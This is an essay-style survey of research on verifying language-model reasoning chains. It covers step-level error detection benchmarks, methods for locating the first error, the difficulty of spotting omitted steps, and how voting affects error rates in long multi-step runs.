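Telling whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error has become fairly easy. Wu and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-120b did this correctly 96.2 per cent of the time, though it identified the exact step only 84.7 per cent of the time. They point out that the solutions come from models that do not reason at length and tend to make elementary mistakes.

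Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from harder material, 80 recent olympiad-level problems. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt the problems, then paid experts to judge all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, which took more than 500 hours. The experts marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient support. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

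One specialized step verifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 at finding the first error on Hard2Verify. The weaker verifiers failed mostly because they approved nearly everything. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps and caught about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best verifier in the study, scored 85.8 when it judged every step but 69.7 when it had to name the first wrong one.

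A verifier that judges steps in order should find the first error less often than it judges individual steps correctly, because it has to judge the faulty step and every step before it correctly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial chains of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1 per cent of the steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5 per cent of the chains. If its judgements were independent and the first error usually came at the third step, we would expect about 83 per cent. So the lower figure need not reflect a separate weakness in locating errors, and the gap between the two figures should grow when the first error comes later.

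DeltaBench contains longer chains about science, code and general reasoning. The newest results, from August 2026, are in Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Jury*, which scored verifiers on every step, again with a harmonic mean, this time of the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps passed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, which listed errors separately and then argued about them, scored 61.5. Tossing a coin for each step would score about 50, so even the better verifiers were not much help on these chains.

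Wang, Singh and colleagues also had a jury of four models examine 1,920 chains that another model had written for a 2026 mathematics competition. The jury reported errors in 372 of the 384 chains that ended in a wrong answer and in 505 of the 1,536 that ended in the right one. Some of those 505 chains probably did contain errors that didn't affect the answer, like step 1 of the chain about ages, and others were probably false alarms, but no human checked which were which.

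The criticisms were still useful. Of the chains the jury faulted, 57.6 per cent had the right answer. When the original model retried those problems and was told only which steps the jury had objected to, it got 71.2 per cent right, and 76.2 per cent when it was also given the jury's explanations.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

In the chain about ages, the model made its mistake in step 1, where it named the numbers n, n + 1 and n + 2. That step is easy to accept because this is a normal way to name consecutive numbers. If the model had stopped after step 4, a hurried reader would object to step 4 instead, since 9 and 11 are obviously not even.

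In a derivation with all its premises written out, this gap cannot arise for a checker who makes no mistakes, because the first false line cannot follow from the true ones before it. In a chain, the checker has to notice that step 1 should have used the word "even". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to deal with this using a method called PRO, which checks whether each block of reasoning follows from what came before and whether it gives a proper basis for the next block. If the two checks disagree, PRO splits the two blocks into smaller steps and checks again. Finally, it lists at most five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency goes away.

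They compared PRO with three other methods on 400 school-arithmetic solutions from ProcessBench, using four language models as checkers. The table gives the ProcessBench score, calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 62.6 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| Premise-augmented chain | 68.6 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 74.3 |
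| Steps grouped by structure | 79.3 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 79.1 |
| PRO | 79.1 | 83.2 | 87.4 | 80.1 |

Grouping the steps helped three of the four checkers considerably. Looking in both directions then added about one point at most. Listing premises gave mixed results, and with two of the checkers it did worse than reading the whole solution at once. (The whole-solution figures come from the benchmark's official results, so the conditions may have differed slightly.)

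PRO did better where errors could carry through more steps. On an artificial arithmetic task, it scored about one point below grouping at the smallest size, but at the largest size it scored 56.5 against 46.6. On medical reasoning with planted errors, Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0 per cent of the errors with PRO and 27.6 per cent with grouping. But with PRO it also accepted fewer of the correct chains, 71.1 per cent instead of 81.8, so part of the gain came from flagging errors more readily.

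Zhang and colleagues also let a step verifier read ahead, which reduced the share of cases in which it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6 to 15.7 per cent. They explain that a verifier that sees only the steps so far often penalizes a detour that later turns out to be useful. But reading ahead can mislead a verifier if it trusts a step because later steps use it. It could then accept the flawed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1, in which the later lines build smoothly on the false line 6.

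Binary search doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues list results for finding the earliest error in records of AI agents carrying out tasks. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0 per cent of cases when asked directly, but in only 18.7 per cent with binary search. Unlike the referee between Anna and Ben, a checker with a single record has no second version to compare it with. It has to judge at every stage whether an error has already occurred, and one wrong judgement sends the search into the wrong half of the record.

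### Errors that leave nothing to point at

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which errors people notice in reasoning chains about the morality of scenes in pictures. They left some chains unchanged and altered each of the others in one of three ways, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

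People noticed 69.0 per cent of the contradictions and 66.3 per cent of the invented details, but only 39.4 per cent of the omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the untouched chains. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered overall detection from 47.0 to 40.5 per cent, but did not change people's stated trust in the system.

Six language models showed the same pattern, catching 30 to 68 per cent of the omissions and 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. Park and colleagues suggest that people and models find omissions harder for the same reason. A checker can object to a particular sentence when there is a contradiction, but to notice an omission, she has to think of what should have been there.

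How well a model detects omissions depends a lot on its instructions. The model caught 31 per cent of them when asked generally to look for errors. It caught 79 per cent when given a list of the kinds of error to look for, without raising more false alarms than before. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90 per cent but also objected to half of the correct chains.

Moral judgements about pictures are very different from mathematics, and some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention. But the result fits what happens with proofs, where a reader who knows the plan more easily notices a missing case. Instructing a verifier to look for omissions may partly substitute for knowing the plan, but only if the verifier can work out what should be there, and it would not have made Poincaré aware of curves that cross themselves.

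### What passing every step leaves open

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses ordinary software to check a model's algebra while the model is still writing. The software picks out each equation that should hold for all values, substitutes some numbers, and compares the two sides. If they differ, it deletes anything the model has written since, adds a remark that the line is wrong, and lets the model carry on. A check takes about 25 milliseconds. On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, this raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and made their answers only 6 or 7 per cent longer.

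This improvement is useful and takes little computation, but each check doesn't take into account the problem or the rest of the chain. Elimelech and colleagues say that it cannot detect misreadings, bad strategies or correct calculations from a mistaken premise. In the chain about ages, the software would have nothing to check, because it skips equations such as 3n + 3 = 30 that are true for only one value of n. If the model had written out n + (n + 1) + (n + 2) = 3n + 3, that equation would have passed the check, and the misreading in step 1 would have gone undetected.

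A step verifier that reads the problem and all the earlier steps can do more. Balcan and colleagues say it should answer "yes" if the latest step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. If an earlier step is wrong, any answer is acceptable. Under this definition the chain about ages fails at step 1, so any answer is acceptable for steps 5 and 6, which contain the whole solution. The definition therefore suits a finished argument better than a chain that corrects itself.

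The definition also doesn't require the chain to make progress toward solving the problem. A model could write that 8 is even, 10 is even, 12 is even, and so on, and pass every check without finding anyone's age. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this and say it matters more for proofs than for checking that no action in a plan is unsafe.

They also separate two kinds of mistake by the verifier, accepting a bad step and rejecting a good one. Suppose a model proposes a correct next step one time in five, and a solution needs 20 steps. Without a verifier, it would almost never succeed. With a perfect verifier and up to 30 attempts at each step, it would finish about 97 per cent of the time. A verifier that rejected half of the good steps would only double the number of attempts needed. But if a verifier accepted every good step and one bad step in 20, one in six of the steps it accepted would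 be bad, because the model proposes four times as many bad steps as good ones. The chance of a correct solution would then be under 3 per cent.

The weaker verifiers on Hard2Verify mostly made the more damaging mistake of approving almost everything. A model that relied on them to choose its steps would hardly benefit.

### Shuffled examples

Poincaré thought that the order of the steps in a proof matters much more than the steps themselves. In 2025 Dacheng Li and colleagues reported a similar-sounding result after training a language model on a stronger model's reasoning chains, which they had damaged in various ways. Damage to the content, such as wrong final answers, did the trained model little harm, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more.

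An argument's validity generally depends more on correct numbers than on the order of its lines, so this comparison does not clearly count in Poincaré's favour. One wrong number can make a derivation invalid. If every line names the lines it uses, shuffling them leaves the dependency graph unchanged, and a patient reader can put them back in order.

Training is different because the model never has to rely on any particular example being true. It had presumably learned arithmetic already, so a wrong sum in an example would do little to change how it adds. It could still learn from the examples how to proceed, such as when to split a problem up, check a result or go back. A chain with a wrong answer still shows this, but shuffling the steps removes it. The experiment is therefore relevant to how a reasoner learns to find arguments, and Poincaré connected a feeling for order with invention.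 But it does not support the bolder reading that seeing the order of an argument is evidence that its conclusion is true.

### A million steps in a row

Other experiments have given models the plan and tested only whether they could carry it out. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. Every turn was equally easy, yet the models became less accurate as the run went on, partly because seeing their earlier mistakes in the text made them more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before each turn largely avoided this effect.

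The simple formula for errors in a long derivation assumes the same independent risk at every step, so it can be too optimistic for a model that rereads its own work. Poincaré worried about readers who forget what they have established, whereas these models would have done better without some of the text in front of them.

Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a run of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers supplied the strategy and asked a language model for each move in a fresh call. The call included only the current position and what the model needed for that move, so old mistakes could not accumulate in its text. They repeated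 the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

Suppose each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Taking a single answer per move would lead to about 10,000 errors. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a million, and the whole run has roughly a one in three chance of being perfect. With a lead of four votes, that chance rises to about 99 per cent, and the model answers only a little more than four times per move on average.

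Voting requires answers that can be compared, which is easy in the puzzle because any two correct answers are identical. Lists of errors in a reasoning chain seldom are. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that their jurors rarely picked exactly the same steps, so a simple majority vote caught only 38 to 63 per cent of the wrong steps. Pooling all the objections or letting the jurors argue worked better.

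It also needs someone to divide the task into small steps beforehand. That is easy for the Towers of Hanoi, because the strategy is well known, but a mathematician looking for a proof doesn't yet know what the steps are.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. Correlated errors, which limited what extra readers of a proof could achieve, can make voting less accurate than a single answer. Suppose that in one position out of 100,000 the model gives the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent of the time. A run of a million moves will include about ten such positions. With a single answer, the model has a 40 per cent chance of getting each of them right. If voting continues until one move leads by four votes, the chance falls to about 16 per cent.
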